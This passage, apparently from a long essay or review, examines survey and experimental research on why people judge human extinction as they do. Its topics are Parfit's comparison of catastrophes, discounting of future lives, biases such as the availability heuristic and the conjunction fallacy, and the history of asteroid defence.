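The "very good future" version had the largest effect, but it also changed the facts participants were asked to judge, so it is weak evidence that people neglect the future. Participants read that humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression, and would reach this future even after a catastrophe that killed 80% of people. They also read that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Someone who changed their answer after reading this may already have been thinking about the future but expecting much less of it. Schubert called the version "very strong" and doubted that a milder one would persuade quite as many people.

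It also settled whether humanity would recover. The reminder says only that recovery is possible, while this version says that it happens. A little arithmetic shows how much that could matter. Let the death of everyone now alive have a badness of 100, let L be the badness of losing the future, and let r be the chance that humanity recovers after 80% die. The step from no catastrophe to 80% dead then has a badness of 80 + (1 − r)L, because it kills 80% of people and may also lead to the loss of the future. The step from 80% to 100% has a badness of 20 + rL. It is the worse of the two only if

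(2r − 1)L > 60.

If recovery is certain, L has to be above 60. If the chance of recovery is 75%, L has to be above 120. If the chance is 50% or less, the left side is zero or negative, so no value of L is large enough. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the future is worth a million times as much as everyone alive today, doubt that civilisation would recover from the loss of 6.4 billion people, and say that the greater difference is between no catastrophe and 80% dead.

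Schubert acknowledged that people may doubt humanity would recover from near-extinction, but none of the five versions separates this doubt from low expectations of the future. A version stating that humanity would recover to a world much like today's would help separate the two.

Even when told that humanity was certain to recover from near-extinction and go on to a wonderful future, 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans did not find extinction uniquely bad. They are unlikely to have overlooked that future, since they had just read about it. Some may not have believed the description, and others may hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

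### Who the percentages leave out

The percentages exclude everyone who gave a different ranking. This removed 17% of the British participants who saw the plain comparison and 22% of those who saw the reminder. People ranked the outcomes after reading their version, so the version may have affected who was excluded, which could bias the results.

The published counts put a limit on how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose every excluded British participant who saw the plain comparison would have found extinction uniquely bad, and every excluded one who saw the reminder would not. The shares finding extinction uniquely bad would then be 37% with the plain comparison and 39% with the reminder. For the Americans, the same assumptions give 29% and 33%. These assumptions are about as unfavourable to the researchers as possible, and the share is still slightly higher with the reminder, so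 the exclusions can't explain the reminder's whole effect.

Schubert advised against reading much into the excluded answers, since online surveys always attract some answers that are hard to understand. That seems fair for the online samples, but it is less convincing for the Oxford students. Of the 99 who saw the plain comparison, 34 gave such answers, against 15 of the 97 who read about the very good future, and carelessness should have been about equally common in both groups. Some students may have thought it would be worse to live on in the ruins than for everyone to die, and fewer may have thought so after reading that the survivors' descendants would flourish.

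### Does reflection lead people to Parfit's view?

In both the British and the American samples, people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. The researchers call this suggestive and think people might agree with Parfit more often if they reflected more carefully.

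The relationship is weak. The American odds ratio of 1.2 would raise a share of 19% to about 22%. The 1.6 printed for Britain is probably a misprint, because the coefficient beside it implies about 1.16. High scorers also differ from low scorers in other ways, such as education and comfort with numbers, any of which could explain the result.

An experiment that prompts only some people to reflect would be better evidence. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran one on a related question in *Population ethical intuitions*, asking participants to compare imaginary populations. Participants cared about both the total and the average level of welfare, and prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with the better total. This supports the idea that reflection moves people towards one of Parfit's two reasons. However, the participants were not judging catastrophes,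 and a person who wants a larger total may still think that killing 80% of humanity is the bigger step.

The answers of people devoted to reducing existential risk don't settle the matter either. Of the 28 who saw the plain comparison and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for such work. But they recruited these people through existential-risk groups on social media and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them probably already knew Parfit's argument. They may have taken up the cause because they agreed with the argument, or come to agree with it afterwards.

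### Low expectations of the future

How bad it is to lose the future depends on what the future would be like. The 183 Americans in the separate sample expected it to be about as good as the present, averaging 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant "about as good" and 7 "much better". The better they expected it to be, the worse they thought extinction was (a correlation of 0.51). The belief that adding a happy person improves the world correlated less strongly with how bad they thought extinction was (0.22). Schubert mentions another preliminary study in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, and thinks this pessimism may be a key reason they don't consider extinction more important.

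People may also have demanding standards for a good future. Caviola and colleagues found that participants wanted more happy than unhappy people before they would call a population good on balance. A future that resembles the present, with a lot of misery in it, would therefore be worth less to them than to a utilitarian who weighs happiness and suffering equally. The same participants thought it good to create new happy people, so most don't seem indifferent to future lives as such.

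Philosophers are divided about the quality of the future too. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that Parfit wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. He adds that people who worry about what humans do to animals and the natural world are especially likely to doubt that extinction would be bad. A reminder about the future would give people with these doubts no reason to agree with Parfit, because they have not forgotten it.

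Schubert thinks pessimism is easier to deal with than a deep moral conviction would be, because people can learn that the world has improved. But it may still be hard, because people don't always accept what a researcher tells them about an imaginary future. *The long term future*, a survey of 403 college-educated Americans, asked them to choose between two civilisations that each last a million years, one with a billion people in every generation and the other with ten billion. They were told that everyone would be equally happy and that there would be no overpopulation or shortage of resources. Even so, the 74 people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation mostly mentioned resources, crowding and overpopulation.

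Only 34 people strongly preferred the larger civilisation, and 125 were indifferent. All of them had just read a passage arguing that more happy people are better, so few of them can have overlooked the idea. If many people don't think a civilisation is better for having ten times as many happy lives, they are unlikely to judge how bad extinction is by the number of future lives it prevents.

### Wanting humanity to continue

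People might instead value the survival of humanity for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare two histories. In one, humanity lasts 300 years with a billion people alive at a time. In the other, it lasts 300,000 years with a million people alive at a time. Both histories have the same total years of life, the same total number of people and the same happiness, so someone who cares only about total welfare should have no preference. Participants preferred the longer history.

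The researchers take this as evidence that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond the welfare of those who live. This fits the finding by Coleman's team that the loss of all human progress was among the strongest reasons people gave for thinking extinction bad. It also resembles Parfit's second reason, since 300,000 years leave much more time for discoveries than 300.

The preference has other possible explanations. A world of a million people sounds uncrowded, which could easily appeal to the respondents who worried about resources even after reading that there was no shortage. An end in 300 years is only about ten generations away, so participants may have thought of their own descendants. Those who imagined a violent end might have preferred the long history because it would finish with a million deaths rather than a billion. Comparing 30,000 and 300,000 years, with the same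 final population, would remove most of these problems. The researchers planned to test whether people find more personal meaning in life when they know that humanity will continue for a long time.

People seem to have a similar preference about individual lives. In *Extension and replacement*, Masny (2025) observes that many people would rather extend a happy life than create a new one, even if total welfare is the same, and that philosophers have struggled to justify this. He proposes a justification that he applies to persons, animals and humanity as a whole. If something like it is correct, people who prefer a longer human history are not necessarily adding up welfare incorrectly.

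People can want humanity to continue and still give the low figures for the plain comparison. For extinction to be more than twice as bad as near-extinction, even if recovery were certain, the end of humanity would have to be as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. Many people may care a great deal about humanity's survival without thinking its end would be that bad.

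## How people weigh lives in the distant future

Most of the people who will never exist if humanity dies out would have lived centuries or millennia from now, so anyone who gives later lives less weight has less reason to mind losing them. Temporal discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it occurs, for whatever reason. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish this from pure time preference, which means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later.

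The two are easy to confuse, because someone who would rather save 100 lives today than 100 lives a century from now may have reasons other than the date, such as doubt that the later rescue will happen. A future government could cancel the programme, or a disaster could kill the people it was meant to help. Economists call the chance of such a disaster the "catastrophe" or "hazard" rate, according to Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn’t Into the Future*. The risk of extinction by itself justifies only modest discounting. The specialists mentioned earlier gave a median estimate of 6% for the chance of extinction this century. If every later century carried the same risk, humanity would have a 73% chance of lasting 500 years, and one life now would count for about 1.4 lives then.

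People may also expect later generations to be richer or to have better technology. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so it makes sense to discount money that goes to richer descendants. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting a later outcome because it does less good from discounting the good itself. Wealth is a poor reason to discount lives, since a rich person loses at least as much by dying as a poor one. Better technology is a stronger reason if it will save the same people without our help. That may well be true of cancer, but only partly of extinction. Later generations might learn to prevent a catastrophe that is still far off, but their technology can't help if extinction happens before they develop it.

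Another reason is that people feel weaker ties to strangers. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, cite research in which people felt less moral concern and obligation, and were less willing to help, the further in the future the recipients lived. Many people think it right to put their own family first. But a stranger born in the year 3000 is hardly closer to anyone alive today than one born in the year 12000, so this reason should matter most over the first few generations and very little after that.

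A person who still prefers the earlier rescue after setting all of this aside has a pure time preference. This preference is hard to observe because people may not believe researchers who tell them that a rescue in 100 years is certain.

### Two discounting formulas

Under exponential discounting, N lives saved t years from now count for as much as

N/(1 + r)^t

lives saved today, where r is the yearly discount rate. Each extra year of delay takes away the same proportion of what is left. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this kind of model in 1937, with a single rate in place of all the separate reasons for discounting. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but Frederick and colleagues recount that other economists adopted the model almost at once, both to describe people and to guide policy.

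Under hyperbolic discounting, the same lives count for

N/(1 + kt),

where k sets how steeply the curve falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure time preferences*, note that this curve often fits people's actual choices somewhat better, while the exponential one is supposed to show how a rational person would choose.

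The exponential and hyperbolic curves are almost the same over a few years but very different over centuries. With exponential discounting at 3% a year, one life now counts as much as about 2.6 million lives 500 years from now (1.03^500). With hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.03, it counts as much as only 16 (1 + 0.03 × 500).

The difference between constant and hyperbolic discounting can decide whether extinction counts as more than twice as bad as near-extinction. For that, losing the future must be at least as bad as another 4.8 billion deaths. Suppose births continue forever at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year. With a constant 3% discount, all those future lives count for about 4.3 billion present lives, just short of the 4.8 billion needed. On the hyperbolic curve, the first million years alone count for about 45 billion, and the total keeps growing for as long as humanity lasts.

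### How many future lives equal one life today

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) is the best-known attempt to measure how people weigh future lives. The researchers surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acted. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. Interviewers then changed the number of future lives and asked again. The researchers used the answers to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today.

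The table compares these medians with two curves, both drawn to pass through the median for 25 years.

| Years ahead | Median number of future lives equal to one life now | Hyperbolic curve, k = 0.2 | Constant rate of about 7.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 11 | 11 | 36 |
| 100 | 44 | 21 | about 1,300 |

The hyperbolic curve fits the medians well up to 50 years but is too low at 100, while the constant rate is far too high at 50 and 100. The close fit is partly luck, because the medians come from different people in three separate surveys. However, Cropper and colleagues also rejected a constant rate in their own tests.

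The figure of 44 describes few respondents. Given a choice between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 lives in 100 years, 47% chose the 100. If another 4% of respondents had done the same, the median would have been above 70. About 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. *Discounting Human Lives* (1991), an earlier report by the same team, reports that about 44% of respondents in the Washington survey chose to save lives now whether the alternative would save 1,000 or 15,000 people in 50 years. These people don't seem to have had an exchange rate between present and future lives.

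Survey respondents' explanations suggest why some people choose to save lives now rather than in the future. In the Maryland survey, 47% of those who chose the present both times picked the reason that future lives "will be saved some other way". In Washington, where respondents answered in their own words, 31.7% of those who always chose the present said that one should live day by day, 31.3% mentioned technological progress and 15.4% said that the future is uncertain. Living day by day comes closest to pure time preference, which means valuing future lives less simply because they come later, though it could also mean that the future is too uncertain to plan for.

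Confidence in a later rescue explains only part of the discounting. When the team removed the people who gave that reason, the average discount rate over 100 years fell only from about 3% to 2.7%. Self-interest seems to matter a little. Older people discounted more, as did parents of young children when the delay was 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children during childhood. Respondents also discounted lives over five years at nearly the same rate as money (a median of 17% a year, against 20%). Some may have applied a habit learned from money, even though nobody can invest a saved life and earn interest on it.

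### Different questions, different answers

In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of a survey about saving lives now or in the future. The answers varied widely with the version, and the answers to many versions showed no preference for the present generation over later ones.

Hardisty and colleagues list seven question formats from this survey. In the choice format, people pick one of two programmes, as in the telephone surveys. In the matching format, they fill in the number of future lives that would make the two programmes equally good. People discounted future lives less in the matching format. Frederick suspected that people take a choice between different numbers of present and future lives as a hint that they ought to discount, "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". The matching format doesn't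 give them this hint, because it leaves the number of future lives blank.

Choice questions may still measure real preferences. Hardisty and colleagues compared choice and matching for sums of money with delays of up to 50 years. Matching seemed to give people fewer hints, but answers to the choice questions better predicted whether people smoked and paid off their credit cards. Researchers have no comparable behaviour to help them check people's answers about lives in the next century.

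Frederick also invited people to comment on their answers. *Discounting* (2011), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that none of the 29 people who explained their choice said they cared less about future people. They doubted that the deaths would happen or that governments would keep long-term promises. This is weak evidence, because few people would write down that they care less about their descendants. Even if all 29 were candid, the true share of people who care less could still be about 10%.

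Preferences can reverse when a question spreads the benefits over several generations. MIT World's *When I'm 64*, a summary of a lecture by Frederick, describes a choice between saving 300 lives in the present generation and saving 100 in the present generation and 100 in each of the next two. Both programmes save 300 people, so anyone with a pure time preference should choose the first, but 80% chose the second because it seemed fairer. In *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, a survey of nearly 10,000 people in Britain, only a minority chose the health or flood policy that most benefited their own generation. But the later generations in that survey were those of people's children and grandchildren, whom they may care about for family reasons that don't extend to the year 3000.

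*Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* (Guyse, Keller and Huynh, 2020) similarly notes that the evidence for discounting lives comes from comparing the present with a single later date, not with a sequence of dates. The telephone surveys don't show that Americans think a life in 100 years is worth one forty-fourth of a life today. But a question about sharing lives among generations also involves fairness, so the answers don't prove that people weigh all lives equally either.

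### One life now or ten later

If doubt explains much of the discounting, changing the chance of success should change people's choices. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, in six studies with 5,095 Americans in total. In the first study, 246 people chose between saving one person now for certain and saving ten people in the future with a stated chance of success. The chance rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the ten people lived 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now, which made 44 choices in all.

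Someone who counts every life equally and judges by expected value should choose the ten future people whenever the chance of success is above 10%, however distant they are, because the expected number of lives saved is then greater than one. Participants required a much higher chance. A rough calculation from the published regression suggests that half of them chose the ten people in 100 years only once the chance reached about 82%. For 1,000 years and beyond, the same calculation implies that fewer than half would have chosen the ten even at 100%, though the estimates for the longest delays are unstable.

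The next two studies gave the present rescue only a 50% chance of success. The alternative was to save one future life in one study and ten in the other. The table shows the average chance of success that people required of the future rescue before they chose it.

| Years ahead | One future life | Ten future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 60.5% |
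| 100,000 | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| Threshold if all lives count equally | 50% | 5% |

With one life on each side, people valued present and future lives fairly close to equally. A threshold of 65.5% implies that a life 100,000 years away is worth 50/65.5, or about 0.76, of a life today. If the discounting is exponential, the rate is about 0.0003% a year. Someone who discounted lives at even 1% a year could not give that answer, because one life today would outweigh any number of lives that could plausibly exist 100,000 years from now.

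With ten future lives, the thresholds should have fallen to a tenth of their previous level, but they hardly moved. Taken literally, the new thresholds imply that each life 100,000 years away is worth about 0.08 of a present life, roughly a tenth of the value in the other study. The two groups probably did not value distant people so differently. More likely, participants mainly compared the two percentages and paid little attention to the number of lives, much as the shoppers in the bird study did.

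Participants showed the same preference for the present when the researchers fixed the future rescue's chance of success at 50% and varied the present one's. A 50% chance of saving ten people saves five lives in expectation, so someone who counts lives equally would always choose it over saving one person. On average, participants switched to saving one person in the present once the chance of success reached 42.7% if the ten people lived 100 years from now, and 29.6% if they lived 100,000 years from now.

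Law and colleagues calculated these average thresholds only from participants who switched exactly once at each distance, about 154 of 489 people in the one-life column and 203 of 499 in the ten-life column. This excluded everyone who chose the present life every time, so the averages probably understate how strongly the whole sample favoured the present.

Participants may also have trusted the stated chances less when the rescue was further away. Few people would believe that anything done today has a 90% chance of saving ten particular lives in 100,000 years, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can predictably influence events that far ahead. But for doubt alone to raise the threshold from 5% to 51.8%, a person would have to think the real chance of saving people in 100 years was only about a tenth of the stated one.

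### Whether doubt is a reason or an excuse

People who care little about future generations might say the future is uncertain to justify a decision they have already made. Law and colleagues first changed people's doubt about the future to test whether it affected their concern, then changed their concern to test whether it affected their doubt.

Researchers told 960 people that, according to experts, efforts today have at best a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reducing future risks. People's own confidence afterwards averaged 39%, 55% and 72%, respectively. Their concern for future generations rose slightly with the experts' figure, but the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,803 people, using only the 10% and 90% figures. People who read the higher figure scored higher on all four measures of concern, including how morally obliged they felt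 to help future people.

The higher figure raised confidence by about 33 points on a 100-point scale but felt obligation by only about 6. Some of the other measures may exaggerate the effect on concern. The team's Longtermism Beliefs Scale, for example, partly measures whether respondents think people today can affect the future, so someone who has just read that such efforts usually work will naturally score higher. The question about obligation avoids this problem, and its result suggests that doubt lowers concern only slightly.

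Law and colleagues also tested whether caring more about future people makes people more confident that they can help them. Half of the 1,098 participants imagined clearing broken glass from a hiking trail to protect later hikers, then read an argument that people's welfare matters whenever they live. The other half read about the importance of taking water on a hike. The argument raised scores on the longtermism scale from 61.3 to 65.4, but confidence in helping the future was almost the same in both groups (62.7 and 61.8). Law and colleagues conclude that doubt is unlikely to be an excuse people invent for caring less about the future.

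The experiment was too weak to support that conclusion because it raised concern by only about 4 points. Based on how concern and confidence varied together in this sample, confidence should have risen by only about 2 points even if concern were its sole cause. The observed difference of 0.9 is compatible with both zero and 2 points. An exercise that changed concern much more would be a better test.

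Law and colleagues also found that general sympathy for future people only weakly predicts what someone will give up for them. Syropoulos and colleagues report that 23.5% of Americans score high enough on the longtermism scale to count as longtermists, but they caution that its questions don't mention any cost to people alive today. In Law and colleagues' task with ten future lives, scores on the scale explained at most 5% of the variation in the chance of success that people required for the future rescue.

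Across several studies with 4,032 participants, Syropoulos and colleagues found that people who scored high on concern for the future also expressed more moral concern than others for people alive today, including members of other social groups. Some of this may come from a general tendency to agree with kind-sounding statements, but the findings don't support what critics of longtermism often suspect, that concern for the future replaces concern for the present.

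### Picturing the far future

Economists have long suspected that people neglect the future because they picture it poorly. Frederick and colleagues trace the idea to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who argued in 1889 that people imagine their future wants incompletely, especially remote ones. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so future pleasures look smaller than they are. Both were writing about a person's own future, but newer research cited by Law and colleagues extends the idea to helping others. It suggests that people imagine uncertain future events less vividly, and that imagining events vividly can make people more willing to help. Uncertainty could therefore weaken concern for later generations partly by making them harder to picture.

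A thousand years and a hundred thousand years may seem much the same to people who can hardly picture either. That would help explain why thresholds rose by only a few percentage points as the delay grew a thousandfold. The results also suggest that people need not be indifferent to a future they can hardly picture. Participants could hardly have pictured the year 100,000, but when the choice was between one present life and one life at that distance, they still gave the future life about three quarters of the weight of the present one.

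Psychologists often treat distance in time as one kind of psychological distance. Something can also feel distant because it happens far away, affects unfamiliar people or may never happen. Syropoulos and colleagues cite behavioural and brain research suggesting that people process distance in time and social distance in similar ways. One possible explanation for inaction on climate change is therefore that people care too little about harms that will fall mostly on strangers in later generations.

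People may also do little about climate change because they doubt that the policies will work, even if they value future lives. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues suggest this in *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?*, which surveyed representative samples in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most respondents said they cared about future generations. Saying so required no sacrifice, so the answers can't show how much they would give up. But Frederick's respondents also doubted that policies would work, because they did not trust governments to keep a programme going for 100 years.

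## How people judge and act on the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe

A person can give future lives full weight and still do nothing about extinction, because it doesn't seem like something that could really happen. Humanity has no past example of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, gives the best-known account of why this lack of precedent matters. His chapter *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) applies decades of laboratory research on judgement to catastrophes that could end humanity.

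In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Wiener (2016) contrasts unprecedented catastrophes with the familiar tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to take too much, and together they ruin it. Societies can solve that problem because they see the damage and learn to cooperate, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener blames political neglect of such dangers partly on an "unavailability heuristic" (people ignore a danger when no example comes to mind) and partly on numbness towards very large numbers of deaths. He also blames underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence normally discourages carelessness, but no court would be left to punish whoever ended civilisation.

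Wiener also thinks experts worry more than the public about these dangers, and less than the public about dangers the public has seen. Surveys only partly support this, because the typical American's estimate of the chance of extinction is close to the specialists'. The two groups may disagree less about the odds than about how much to do about it.

### Judging by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most said that more begin with R, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park", but more have R as their third letter. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study that found similar errors about causes of death. People thought that murder killed more people than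 diabetes, and that accidents killed as many as disease, which actually killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that these errors correlated very closely with the coverage of deaths in two newspapers (0.85 and 0.89).

The availability heuristic could push estimates of extinction risk up or down, so these results don't show that people underestimate it. In the 1978 study people overestimated rare causes of death, presumably because newspapers report murders and seldom report deaths from diabetes. Human extinction has never happened, so it has never been reported, but films, novels and religious texts describe it often enough that most people can picture it.

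Research on floods is more relevant because it concerns events larger than any that people remember. Many people who live on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. The geographer Robert Kates described them in 1962 as "very much prisoners of their experience", because they prepared only for losses as large as those in recent floods. Later work found that dams and levees can increase the average yearly loss. They stop small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, which makes the rare flood that gets through more damaging.

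Yudkowsky concludes that people treat the small hazards they have lived through as an upper limit on what could happen, and that they may therefore underestimate the risk of extinction. The first claim rests on Kates's observations of real communities, but Kates did not ask anyone about the end of humanity, so the second is an extrapolation.

The past is a reasonable guide to some dangers. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural events such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions had carried a 1% chance of extinction in every century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion (0.99^2000). With a 0.05% chance per century, it would be about 37%. Humanity's survival is therefore good evidence that natural risks are small, although some philosophers give it less weight because nobody would have been around to observe extinction. It is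 hardly evidence about the risks from nuclear weapons, which have existed since 1945, or from engineered viruses. Judging these newer risks by our long survival is similar to living behind a new levee and relying on records from before the neighbours built on the flood plain.

Experts make such mistakes too. When the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could be used for weapons, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!", because he thought the possibility remote. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates, lost more than $500 million in a single day. Its model, based on past prices, had assigned almost no probability to the market conditions behind the loss.

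People also tend to be overconfident when they call something nearly impossible. In a 1977 experiment, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right only 90% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that an expert who puts a danger at a million to one, without accident statistics or a precise model, deserves much less confidence than those odds would normally warrant. But the questions in that experiment had surprising answers, and people who say that the world will not end tomorrow are right far more than 90% of the time. Overconfidence also undermines firm predictions of disaster. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and calls the figure "complete gibberish".

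### Living with a danger and reading about it

In laboratory gambles, people who read the odds choose as if rare outcomes were likelier than they are, while people who learn the odds by playing repeatedly choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. One reason for the difference is that a few rounds often include no rare outcome. Someone who plays ten rounds with a 5% chance of disaster in each has a 60% chance of never seeing one. Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, also point to how people learn from outcomes and how well they remember them.

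As Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) observe in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, nobody alive to think about the probability of human extinction has experienced it. People know extinction only from descriptions, so the laboratory results seem to imply that they would overrate its probability.

That may be too simple, because people do have experience of days without a catastrophe. If the chance of a global catastrophe were one in 1,000 every year, a person who lived to 80 would have a 92% chance of never seeing one. Maier and colleagues cite research in which experience influenced choices more than stated odds did, even when people had both. They also cite a review of natural hazards which found that personal experience strongly affected how risky people thought a hazard was, while its likelihood had little effect. If people judge extinction risk the same way, decades of safety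 could outweigh a published estimate. The experiments used gambles for money and the review covered hazards such as floods, so neither settles whether experience or stated odds would matter more for extinction.

Both reactions seem to occur. In 2016 *The Atlantic* caused controversy with an article on a claim that the average person is more likely to die in a mass extinction than in a car accident. Asked to comment, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016) said that people either exaggerate or shrug off huge but improbable disasters. Outrage and attention to the size of the disaster lead them to exaggerate.

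People who have no experience of a danger may judge it by their general feeling about whatever poses it. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) argues that people judge dangers by emotional memories and have none of extinction. In a study from 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that a technology was more useful also came to think it safer, though they had read nothing about its safety. The effect was stronger when they had to answer quickly.

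Yudkowsky recalls feeling no anxiety about AI while expecting it to bring greater benefits than any other technology. After studying the subject in detail, he still expected the benefits but now thought the risks were greater too. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Finucane's result. For the same reason, a listener who admires biotechnology may find it hard to believe in an engineered pandemic.

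### When a danger sounds like fiction

Films and novels give people plenty of imaginary examples of catastrophe. Yudkowsky complains that journalists who write about AI bring up the *Terminator* films as if they were a historical precedent. Even when people know a film is fiction, it can shape which dangers they think of and how they expect events to unfold. For example, they may expect somebody to save the world at the end.

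Fiction may also lead people to dismiss a danger. Yudkowsky notes that the largest catastrophes in recorded history killed up to about 100 million people, and suggests that people think about extinction entirely differently. The phrase "end of the world" makes them think of myths, prophecies and films. Some who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He calls this an anecdotal observation and adds that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk. In later surveys, fewer than one in ten respondents said that extinction would be good, which suggests that the callous reply is unusual. These surveys don't show how often people reject a danger because it reminds them of a film. Researchers could study this by giving two groups the same evidence about a danger and reminding only one group of a film about it.

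A danger is no less likely to be real because it resembles a film. Screenwriters choose disasters for their drama, and some dramatic disasters are possible. Yudkowsky compares dismissing a danger for this resemblance to answering a warning about asteroids with literary criticism, when the chance of an impact depends on astronomy.

A listener has good reason to doubt a detailed story about how the world will end, because every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Yet people often find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities,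 even though a suspension and an invasion together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

Details can also affect what people will pay for protection. Business students who were about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home. A separate group would pay only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, including that flight.

Any one of several disasters could cause human extinction, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will happen. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52%. This tendency could help explain why Americans gave a higher figure for extinction by AI than for extinction from any cause. A listener can therefore be right to find a particular scenario far-fetched and still underestimate the total danger.

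### How asteroid impact became an official concern

For years, astronomers who warned officials about asteroids complained of a "giggle factor". Governments now pay for telescopes to look for dangerous ones, and NASA has practised pushing an asteroid off course.

In 1908 an object from space exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest, but this led to no search for asteroids at the time. Hardly anyone lived there, and the first scientific expedition reached the site only in 1927. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) mentions the explosion when discussing whether a much larger object could cause extinction.

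Scientific opinion began to change in 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contained unusual amounts of iridium, which is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists linked the extinction to a huge buried crater at Chicxulub in Mexico. The US Congress had asked NASA in 1990 to study how to detect asteroids and what to do about them, and the resulting report of 1992 proposed a network of telescopes called Spaceguard.

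In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Four years later NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre wide within a decade. Congress extended the search to objects as small as 140 metres in 2005, and NASA opened an office for planetary defence in 2016. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid's small moon, and shortened its roughly 12-hour orbit by about half an hour.

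The availability heuristic explains part of this history, because people could now picture an impact. But Congress asked for its first studies before the comet hit Jupiter, so seeing that collision can't have started the process. Astronomers had also learned to estimate how often objects of each size strike the Earth, and they could track asteroids and rule them out one by one. The first step, a telescope search, was cheap and threatened nobody's livelihood. These changes came close together, so this case alone can't show which mattered most.

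The danger from asteroids did not grow as they gained official attention. An object about 10 kilometres wide, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. That is a tiny part of the 6% chance that specialists gave for extinction from all causes. Asteroids got official attention mainly because scientists could count them and do something about them, rather than because of their share of the total risk. Wiener warns that precautions against rare catastrophes can reflect misplaced priorities, though a cheap search for asteroids may be worth its cost even when larger dangers get too little attention.

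Despite the new programmes, a 2004 book by Richard Posner, an American judge, still listed asteroid impacts among four catastrophes that deserved more thought and action (reviewed by Parson, 2007, in *The Big One*). Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Planetary defence's increasing focus on objects that could destroy a city therefore does not appear to be the flood-plain error, in which people prepare only for the sizes they have seen.

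A government that takes several catastrophes seriously still has to choose which to avert. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) points out that this choice is not straightforward. It gives the examples of spending $40 million a year on research that might prevent a pandemic, $500 million on a telescope to find asteroids and $2 billion on protecting power grids.

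### Dividing money between several dangers

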